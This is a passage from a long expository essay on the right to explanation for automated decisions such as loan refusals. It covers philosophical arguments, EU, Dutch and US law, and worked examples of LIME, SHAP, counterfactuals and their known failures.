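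Taylor considers this an enormous demand because it would subject banks, hospitals and police forces to more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. She concedes, though, that difficulty alone doesn't refute a right. The philosopher Alex London identified a more serious problem in a 2019 article on medicine, which *Accuracy is not all you need!* quotes at length. Doctors often use treatments that work without knowing why they work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its decisions can be explained, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

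Imagine a clinic choosing between two advisers, each of whom will assess 100 patients. One is right about 90 of them and never gives reasons. The other is right about 85 and always does. If the doctors simply follow the advice, the silent adviser leads to 10 mistakes and the talkative one to 15, and five patients pay for the explanations. Now suppose the doctors check the reasons, catch 8 of the 15 mistakes and wrongly overrule 2 pieces of good advice. That leaves 15 − 8 + 2 = 9 mistakes, one fewer than with the silent adviser. If they catch only 4, they end up with 13. In general, the less accurate adviser comes out ahead on mistakes only if checking the reasons removes more than five of them overall. (The doctors can overrule the silent adviser too, but they have only their own opinion to go on.)

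How people use advice therefore matters, and *Accuracy is not all you need!* bases its case on it. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 55.5% right on their own. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they got 53.9% right, largely because they stuck to their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one. So a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions, either because people ignore its advice or because they stop thinking.

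These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. In most experiments, the usual kinds of automated explanation have made little or no difference to how well people use advice. The article replies that these explanations also left people no better at predicting what the system would do, so people had not really understood the system. That is plausible, but it leaves only a few studies as evidence that explanations help, and those mostly used explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check. The article concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite these problems, nobody can object to it on the basis of its results.

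Suppose, finally, that both advisers lead to 10 mistakes. The clinic should choose the one who gives reasons, because a patient can weigh reasons against their own plans, or notice that a test result belongs to somebody else. How many extra mistakes are worth accepting to get reasons depends on the setting. In medicine it may be very few, since doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis and later tests can often show whether it was right. A lender and an applicant want different things, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. London's argument is therefore strongest in medicine and weaker for loans.

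An institution can sometimes use an opaque model and still explain every rejection. *Accuracy is not all you need!* describes a health insurer that lets such a model approve and pay claims but never reject them. An employee decides all other claims without the model's help, so a person can explain each rejection. One small grievance remains, which is that nobody may be able to tell a claimant why someone else was paid sooner.

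### If people knew what to look for

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions need explanations, but objects to a general requirement that AI be explainable. He would demand an explanation from his daughter if she hit her brother, but not if she burst into dance. Likewise, he thinks explanations should be required for harmful decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. His example of a harmless case is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. At worst, he says, it misses a case that the operator would have missed without it. That assumes operators will listen as carefully as before, which the recruiters give some reason to doubt.

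He also presents a dilemma for anyone who wants explanations from machine learning. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. If people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them down as rules and don't need machine learning. If they don't know, the explanation won't help them.

The loan formula shows a gap in this argument. The lender may be sure that income, debt and missed payments are acceptable considerations but not know whether a missed payment should subtract 5 points or 10. Training a model on data about past borrowers can settle that. Babic and colleagues make the same reply using law school admissions, where a school might agree to consider only college grades and a test score without knowing how best to combine them.

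An explanation can also expose a mistake that nobody had thought to forbid, because people can recognise a bad reason without having listed the good ones in advance. Nobody had written a rule telling the horse classifier to ignore the tag in the corner of the photograph, but researchers knew something was wrong as soon as they saw that it relied on the tag.

The dilemma still partly applies where people can't judge a consideration even after seeing it. If the lender learns that its model marks down people who apply at three in the morning, it may not know whether this is a good reason to do so. For a related reason, Robbins would direct explanations to the person using the system. An applicant who hears that their debt was too high for their income can't tell whether that ratio justified a refusal. Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to address the same problem, but the applicant would still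 receive the explanation.

### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues would ask for justifications of opaque models instead of explanations. They argue that people trust paracetamol, even though scientists don't fully understand how it works, because trials support its use and regulators have approved it. Similarly, an appeal court checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what actually motivated the judge. Babic and colleagues say people can also trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

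Their main example is a queue for kidney transplants in which a patient called Tom is 57th and wants to know why. They think the hospital should answer with moral reasons, such as how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the operation is to succeed and how long he would live with it, and that people have to do this reasoning themselves. They then suppose that the queue holds 50 older white patients in poor health and 50 younger Black patients in good health, including Tom, and that every white patient comes first. That order would be hard to justify, and people can object to it without inspecting the model. Taylor also recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes because she thinks an unjust pattern is enough to act on, although she admits it is unclear how well this would protect each person's autonomy.

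Babic and colleagues' position is closer to Vredenburgh's than it looks. She too thinks people seldom need to know a decision-maker's motives, and much of what she calls normative explanation would count as justification for Babic and colleagues. They disagree about planning, because people can be given a moral defence of how a queue is ordered and still not know how to move up it.

Justification is also less useful when the complaint concerns one person. Huang and Grote use the word to mean the defence of a model as a whole, and separate it from the information someone needs to get a particular decision reversed. The lender could give a good defence of refusing people with 50 points, but it wouldn't help the applicant whose record wrongly shows a second missed payment. Someone has to check the information used in the decision as well as whether the rule is a good one.

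The cause of an output can matter even when the output is right. Robbins describes an algorithm that labels a man dangerous because of his race, and the man happens to be dangerous. Someone who checked only whether the label was correct would miss what was wrong with it. Babic and colleagues allow a similar exception in their appeal court example, where the trial judge's real motive would matter if someone produced evidence that the judge had taken a bribe.

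## What the law accepts as an explanation

European data protection law already gives people a limited right to explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them, or the person has explicitly agreed. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase means. In 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the EU's highest court partly answered the question.

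### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned a customer away because she had supposedly failed an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog. She wanted to know how the agency had assessed her.

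An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment or to explain properly why it couldn't. CDBF, a Swiss website on banking and financial law, reports that the administrative court in Vienna wanted her to receive at least the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula behind the score, and the values the agency had used for her. An expert could recalculate a score from this information, but the customer might not be able to follow it.

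The court that had to enforce the decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency must do in practice. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives the central rule, which is that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how.

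A company's explanation falls short if it says too little, as when a lender writes only that it has assessed the applicant's creditworthiness automatically. Handing over the algorithm and leaving the person to work it out also falls short, because the Court considers this neither concise nor intelligible enough. A description of every step the program took doesn't help either if nobody outside the company can follow it.

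As a middle course, the Court suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant could learn that they would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two. This *counterfactual explanation* is more useful to most applicants than the formula, which they would have to apply to their own record to learn anything from it. The Court says only that such information "could" be appropriate, so other kinds may also be acceptable.

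Companies often respond to requests like these by claiming trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A country may not automatically exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen points out that Austria had such a rule in section 4(6) of its Data Protection Act.

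This stops a company from deciding for itself what it may keep secret. It also means that if a company keeps refusing to explain a decision, the customer needs an official or a judge to look at the file, and few people will go that far over €10 a month.

The ruling doesn't define "meaningful" any further. *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026), an article in the Tilburg Law Review, criticizes this and looks to computer science and American standards agencies for more concrete guidelines.

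### When a score is already a decision

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU limited lenders' ability to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign each refusal. The case, SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21), concerned the German credit bureau's scores. According to a government letter to the Dutch parliament, the court ruled that automatically calculating a probability is itself automated decision-making if the outcome of an application mainly depends on that probability, even when a human takes the final decision.

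Suppose the lender bought its scores from a bureau and an employee refused everyone below 60 without looking further. The bureau's score of 50 would then count as the decision. If the employee also studied payslips and regularly approved people who scored 50, the score probably would not count as the decision. It is less clear how often the employee must depart from the score before it stops being decisive.

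The ruling also lets the applicant ask the bureau for an explanation. The bureau could otherwise reply that it had not refused the application. In the Austrian case, a phone operator refused the contract, but the customer sought an explanation from the agency that had scored her.

### The Dutch draft guidance

On 21 April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published 31 pages of draft guidance on how to explain automated decisions. The consultation closed on 26 May. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a conference workshop the authority held that month, said the guidance would be published later in the year. The draft goes into far more detail than the Court did, but some of it may change.

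The authority says an organisation owes two kinds of explanation. A *general* explanation describes the process for everyone, usually before any decision, for example in a privacy statement. A *specific* explanation covers a decision about one person and is available on request. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what the specific explanation must include: the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, and the relationship between the data and the decision. The essential elements include the weight of each factor and intermediate results such as scores.

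For the loan, the general explanation could give the formula and the threshold, and the specific one would show how the applicant's record came to 50 points. The lender would normally have a month to reply, or up to three months in a complicated case.

The authority also wants plain wording. PPC Land (2026), a digital advertising news site, describes one of the authority's examples, a letter telling a loan applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The authority's improved version says that the organisation has rejected the application and that the amount requested affected the decision most. The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear. "Missed payments may affect your score" would therefore fail, because it doesn't tell the applicant whether they did.

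The improved letter names a factor but gives neither its weight nor the person's data, so it would not satisfy the authority's own list. The authority proposes presenting the explanation in layers. A short overview first gives the decision, the most relevant data and the person's rights, and the reader can click through to the details.

#### From readable to opaque models

The draft sorts models by how well anyone can explain them. The easiest to explain, which it calls insightful models, include small decision trees and short sets of rules. The authority's example is a model that estimates the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for every square metre. In such a model, equal changes in an input produce equal changes in the output, increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction, and few factors interact.

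The loan formula has all three properties. With the curved deduction for debt, it would lose the first but keep the second, because more debt would still always lower the score. A trained model that scored some people higher for a third missed payment would lack both.

Models in the middle, such as large decision trees and formulas with many variables, need extra techniques to make them transparent. The draft discusses counterfactual explanations and feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the output (SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods). The authority doubts that either is enough. It cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, and says organisations may have to add information.

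The authority sees no technique that sufficiently explains automated decisions made by opaque models, including large neural networks. An organisation must therefore work out whether it can meet its duty to explain before using such a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations with opaque models are unlikely to comply.

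The Dutch list goes further than the CJEU did. A lender can compute a counterfactual, the kind of information the CJEU suggested, without understanding its model. But the Dutch list also includes the weights and the intermediate steps, which a counterfactual doesn't supply. If the final guidance keeps this position and the courts accept it, a Dutch lender with an untraceable model of several hundred features will have to replace it or leave the decision to people. The lender can keep the model if the courts consider counterfactuals sufficient. Hogan Lovells advised companies with complex models to raise the question of feasibility during the consultation.

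One example in the draft shows how much a counterfactual can reveal. A lender's automated system refused a Finnish man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This was useless as advice on how to get a loan, but it gave him excellent grounds for a complaint.

The authority does not accept a language model's own account of how it reached an answer. In its example, a model asked for the square root of 9 answers "3", then explains that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. The explanation supports the answer but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it. The same is true of any reasons a lender's language model gives alongside the answer "refuse".

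#### Secrets, gaming and people who never ask

The draft follows the Court on trade secrets. It also deals with *gaming*, where people use an explanation to manipulate the outcome. An organisation may limit an explanation for either reason if the risk is concrete, but it must still give one. It must also tell the person that it has left something out and why, and that they can complain to the authority or go to court. A lender would have trouble showing that its three features invite gaming, since the obvious response to learning the rule about missed payments is to pay on time.

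All of this depends on people asking. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could have a person step in when an automated system makes a decision about them.

The GDPR itself may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments, including to the rules on automated decisions, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Dutch government warned that some of the amendments threaten core principles of data protection, and negotiations were continuing when the Dutch draft appeared.

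### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, now requires them to state the specific, principal reasons, whether a person or a program makes the decision. It expressly rules out saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that told an applicant only "You had 50 points and needed 60" would therefore break the rule, even though the explanation is clear.

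A lender with a points system has to decide which reasons were the principal ones, and the official commentary on Regulation B describes a method. The lender takes people who scored at or just above the threshold, calculates their average points for each factor, and looks for where the applicant fell furthest short. Suppose people who just reach 60 points have on average an income of €32,000, debts of €7,000 and half a missed payment, since 40 + 32 − 7 − 5 = 60. If the applicant is 3 points better than they are on income and 2 points better on debt, but 15 points worse on missed payments, the missed payments are the only reason to report.

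The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. If their averages were €45,000 of income, €4,000 of debt and 0.4 missed payments, the applicant would be 16 points worse than average on missed payments, 10 on income and 1 on debt. Income would then be a likely second reason, although the refusal and the formula are the same. These contrastive explanations use different comparisons, and the applicant doesn't learn which one the lender made.

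Under the American rule, the lender must name a factor that actually led to the refusal, even if applicants can't see what it has to do with repayment. The lender doesn't have to justify the factor or explain how or why it counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

Complex models make this duty harder to meet, because a lender may not know which factors mattered most. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender may not pick the nearest item from the regulator's sample form when the item doesn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but Regulation B still requires specific reasons and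 makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

California is one of two states adding rules that reach beyond credit. From 1 January 2027, it will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to tell people on request about the system's logic and how the business used its output. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by involving a person with real authority to overrule the system. California's privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law governs, and that exemption may cover much of a bank's loan file.

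Colorado's rules are due on the same day. The state's original AI act, which legislators passed in 2024 and later postponed, would have made a lender state its principal reasons, how far the AI system contributed to the decision, what kinds of data it processed and where the data came from. Knowing the source would help anyone with a false entry on their record, such as the person who could not find out where SCHUFA had got the age of their address.

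### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to explanation, in Article 86, which is now due to take effect on 2 December 2027. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including credit-scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

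The words "on the basis of" make Article 86 broader than the GDPR in one respect, because they cover a decision that a loan officer makes personally after considering a score. But people can ask for a narrower explanation, because the lender has to say what part the system played in its decision, but not how the system turned income and debt into points.

Loan applicants may never need Article 86, which applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that another law does provide it for consumer credit. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment. The lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and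 effects on the decision.

Górski treats this as removing Article 86 from credit scoring altogether. But the phrase "to the extent" may mean that Article 86 still applies to some credit scoring. For instance, a person who borrows for a one-person business is not a consumer under the directive, but an AI system has still scored them.

### One refusal under each rule

No court has ruled on the sentences below, but each fits the wording of the rule beside it.

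| Rule | A sentence that would probably do | One that would not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | "Your income of €35,000, debt of €5,000 and two missed payments gave you 50 points. You needed 60, and would have had them with one missed payment." | The formula alone |
| Dutch draft, specific explanation | "You started with 40 points. Income added 35, debt took off 5 and two missed payments took off 20. That made 50, and we refuse applicants below 60." | "Missed payments may have affected your score." |
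| Regulation B | "Two missed payments on your credit record." | "You had 50 points and needed 60." |
| Consumer Credit Directive | "A program estimates from your income, debt and missed payments whether you will repay. We refused you because of its score, which will be wrong if your record is wrong." | "We assess all applications carefully." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "A program gave you 50 points, mainly because of two missed payments, and we refuse everyone below 60 without further review." | "We used AI to assess your application." |

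The American sentence is the shortest, and an applicant whose record wrongly shows a second missed payment would immediately spot the error in it. They would also learn from the GDPR sentence that correcting the error would get them approved.

### Reasons the law would accept

None of these sentences includes a reason why two missed payments should count against anyone. Górski thinks credit law should require that reason too. In his view, applicants now get either too little information, such as the fact that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no clear connection to their situation. He calls the result a regulatory fiction, because lenders formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use.

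Górski's remedy is to require a justification, which a lender would have to draw from legal, procedural and social norms. Despite the title of his article, he doesn't want to abolish technical explanations, and he reads the right to explanation broadly enough to include both them and justifications.

Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive provides a basis for such a justification. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate to the credit. The lender could defend the use of missed payments on that basis, but not a deduction for red shoes. A similar proportionality test would have been interesting in the Austrian case, where an automated credit check kept a customer from getting a contract that cost €10 a month.

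This seems right as an addition to technical explanation, but it would be dangerous as a replacement, because a lender can write a respectable justification without knowing what its model did. In one of Górski's examples, an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% to a rejection. Someone has to obtain that figure before anyone can ask the lender to defend it. Likewise, someone had to find out that the Finnish borrower's sex and language had been used before anyone could ask the lender to defend using them.

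The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". If the lender's model had refused the applicant for applying at three in the morning, a well-argued letter about missed payments would not meet that standard. The lender would have to defend its use of the application time, and would probably struggle to show that this is a financial or economic circumstance.

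## Explaining a black box after the fact

A lender whose model combines several hundred features can't send applicants the formula and expect them to follow it. But it can run the model as often as it likes on real or invented applicants and observe the outputs. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, often from such runs alone. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all produce such explanations, though the Dutch authority considers none of them sufficient on its own. The loan formula is a good test of all three because anyone can check the explanations against it.

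### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain why a classifier filed a message under "atheism", a program does the following:

1. It splits the message into parts that people recognise, in this case words. (For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels.)
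2. It makes thousands of copies with some of the words removed at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It looks for a weighted sum of a few words, say ten, that matches the recorded outputs as closely as possible.

For the last step, the program picks the simple model g that makes this total smallest:

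Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output for it, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The explanation consists of the ten words and their weights in g. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a large image network's output for a photograph took about ten minutes.

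When the features are numbers, the program can change them slightly instead of removing them. It would recover weights of +1 for income, −1 for debt and −10 for missed payments from the loan formula, because the formula is already a weighted sum.

Suppose the lender adds a rule that takes off 12 more points if someone earns under €40,000 and has missed a payment. The refused applicant, with an income of €35,000, a debt of €5,000 and two missed payments, drops from 50 points to 38. If the program tries incomes of €33,000, €35,000 and €37,000, the scores are 36, 38 and 40, and the fitted line rises by 1 point per €1,000. If it tries €25,000, €35,000 and €45,000 and weights them equally, the scores are 28, 38 and 60, and the line rises by 1.6 points per €1,000. The applicant can't learn from either line that earning €40,000 would bring back 12 points at once.

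Somebody has to choose how far from the case the program looks, and the applicant's explanation depends on that choice. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model bends sharply near the case, and they suggest telling users how well the sum fits. The random copies also add some noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

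### SHAP: dividing up the points

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, needs a *baseline* to compare the applicant with. The shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

Under the original formula, a comparison applicant with an income of €40,000, a debt of €5,000 and no missed payments has 75 points, 25 more than the refused applicant. The program turns the comparison applicant into the refused one by changing one feature at a time. Lowering the income removes 5 points, adding two missed payments removes 20, and the debt is the same, so the shares are −5, −20 and 0. With a weighted sum like this one, each share is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the two people's values.

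With the extra 12-point rule, the order of the changes matters. The refused applicant now has 38 points, 37 fewer than the comparison. If income changes first, the drop to €35,000 removes only 5 points, since there are no missed payments yet, and the missed payments then remove 32. If the missed payments come first, they remove 20 points and the drop in income removes 17. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives −11 for income and −26 for missed payments.

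This average is called the *Shapley value*. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a model with M features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. f(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S change before feature i. Income lowers the score by 5 in the half of the orders where it changes before the missed payments, and by 17 in the half where it changes after them.

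Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions for dividing a model's output among its features. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. A decision can still have more than one explanation that meets these conditions, because they don't specify which baseline to use, and changing the baseline can change the main reason for a refusal.

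| Rule and comparison applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula; income 40, debt 5, none missed (75 points) | −5 | 0 | −20 | −25 |
| Original formula; income 50, debt 10, one missed (70 points) | −15 | +5 | −10 | −20 |
| With the 12-point rule; income 40, debt 5, none missed (75 points) | −11 | 0 | −26 | −37 |

Under the original formula, missed payments are the main reason when the applicant is compared with the first person, and income is the main reason when compared with the second. Both answers are correct, just as an American lender can name different principal reasons depending on which group it compares an applicant with. An applicant who sees only a list of shares cannot tell that somebody chose the comparison.

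Users of SHAP normally take many people as the baseline and average the results. With both comparison applicants as the baseline, the original formula gives −10 for income, +2.5 for debt and −15 for missed payments. The program also has to fill in the features it hasn't set yet. It can draw them from the whole population, which may produce people who don't exist, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. Or it can draw them from people who resemble the applicant in the features already set. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), drawing from similar people requires estimates that are difficult to make, and SHAP software draws from the whole population by default. Drawing from similar people can also give a large share to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

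The number of sets doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20 features, so programs usually work from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of model as LIME, but weights the copies so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people should get sentences such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To find one, a program searches for altered data x′ that gets the desired score while staying as close as possible to the person's real data x:

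minimise over x′, while raising λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalizes missing the desired score y′, and the second, d, measures how much the data has changed. The program starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose only the loan applicant's income can change, and each extra €1,000 adds 0.1 to d. With λ at 0.01, the best compromise is an income of €40,000 and a score of 55. At 0.1 it is €44,500 and 59.5, and at 1 it is €44,950 and 59.95.

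When several features can change, the program needs a way to compare a thousand euros with a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation*, which is how far a typical person is from the middle value, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

This measure tends to favour changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, so the explanation stays short.

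Under the original formula, the applicant would reach exactly 60 points with one missed payment fewer, or with an income of €45,000. If the typical deviation is €8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, the distances are 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 for income and 1 for the missed payment, and the program reports the missed payment. If incomes are more spread out and the typical deviation is €20,000, the distance for income is only 0.5, and the program reports income. The applicant's explanation then depends on how much other people earn. (If more than half of the people in the data have no missed payments, the typical deviation for that feature is zero, and the lender has to find another measure.)

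The lender should report both counterfactuals, because it usually doesn't know whether the applicant's record is correct. An applicant whose record wrongly shows a second missed payment needs to hear about that payment, which also gives them grounds for a challenge. Someone who really missed both payments can't undo one, so they need to hear about income, although a raise of €10,000 is a lot to ask. Wachter and colleagues also think several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the single closest one.

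Their search treats the features as independent. That is reasonable for finding errors in a record, since a payment wrongly recorded as missed doesn't change anyone's income. It is less reasonable for giving advice, because a person who moves to a city for a better-paid job may also have to borrow more.

The search can also return people who couldn't exist. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Early versions gave a race of 0.3 and a grade average of −1.6. After the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race and rescaled the distances, they got usable explanations. According to one, a black student would have had an average predicted score if their exam result had been 33.5 instead of 28 and they had been white.

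### Explanations that disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same output and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. All worked at technology or finance companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method scored a bankruptcy as contributing to the refusal and another scored it as favouring approval.

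To measure how common this is, the researchers applied six methods to models for four datasets, covering criminal records, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records (the COMPAS dataset), 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when the features were large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Two other methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

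Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two methods can measure different things and both be correct. The *gradient* method measures how much the output changes for a small change in each feature. On the loan formula it gives 10 for missed payments and 1 each for income and debt (ignoring signs), so missed payments rank first. A variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which gives 35 for income, 20 for missed payments and 5 for debt, so income ranks first. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods disagreed strongly in all their tests on the COMPAS data.

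People using the methods rarely seem to know which question they want answered. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar results. This could spare a lender some confusion, but the explanations can still be wrong even when they agree.

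### Maps that ignore the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the model. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, gradually destroying everything the network had learned. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

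Maps made with the plain gradient and with a method called GradCAM changed as they should. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed even when the whole network was random. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, and its pictures looked very similar to some of the maps. A bird's outline seems a plausible reason for answering "bird", so a person looking at such a map would have no reason to be suspicious.

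Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the picture. Its maps still showed the bird after several layers had been randomized, but their signs, which distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, no longer matched those in the original map.

The verdict on the failed methods may be too harsh. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed the first test when other researchers repeated it with pictures that combined several objects or parts of objects. If a picture contains just one object, even a random network may have little else to highlight. Passing doesn't prove much either, because a map can change along with the model and still point to the wrong features.

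### What a share cannot tell anyone

In the first row of the table above, debt has a share of 0 only because both people owe the same amount. Every extra thousand euros of debt still lowers the score by a point, but an applicant could easily read the 0 as meaning that debt doesn't matter to this lender. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found a published study of clinical trials that made the same inference from Shapley values near zero, concluding that certain entry criteria had no effect on the result.

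With the loan formula, a careful reader can avoid the mistake by looking at the baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this doesn't work for more flexible models. Their proof covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method with two properties: the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and a feature that acts independently of the others gets the share it would get by itself.

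The loan example can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Compare the applicant's income of €35,000 with a baseline of €40,000. In the first model, the score rises by 1 point for every €1,000 of income, so income has a share of −5. In the second, the score falls by 1 point per €1,000 between €33,000 and €37,000, then climbs by a total of 7 points between €37,000 and €40,000. The score at €40,000 is still 5 points higher than at €35,000, so income's share is also −5. A €1,000 raise would increase the applicant's score under the first model but lower it under the second, and the applicant can't tell from the share which model the lender uses.

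The theorem says that for any pair of behaviours like these,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

*Specificity* is how reliably someone recognises the first behaviour from the shares, and *sensitivity* is how reliably they recognise the second, each measured on the model where they do worst. Someone who ignores the shares and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit. The theorem applies to models flexible enough to bend like the second one, which includes neural networks but not plain weighted sums.

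This result describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict from the shares whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the feature had much effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the table datasets, but no method did well on the images.

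The experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than the theorem is, because the researchers took a higher share as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This reading fails even on the loan formula, where the applicant's income has a share of −5 but a higher income would still help. A sensible user would notice that the share is negative because the applicant earns less than the comparison person. The theorem is a stronger objection because it applies to every possible way of reading the shares.

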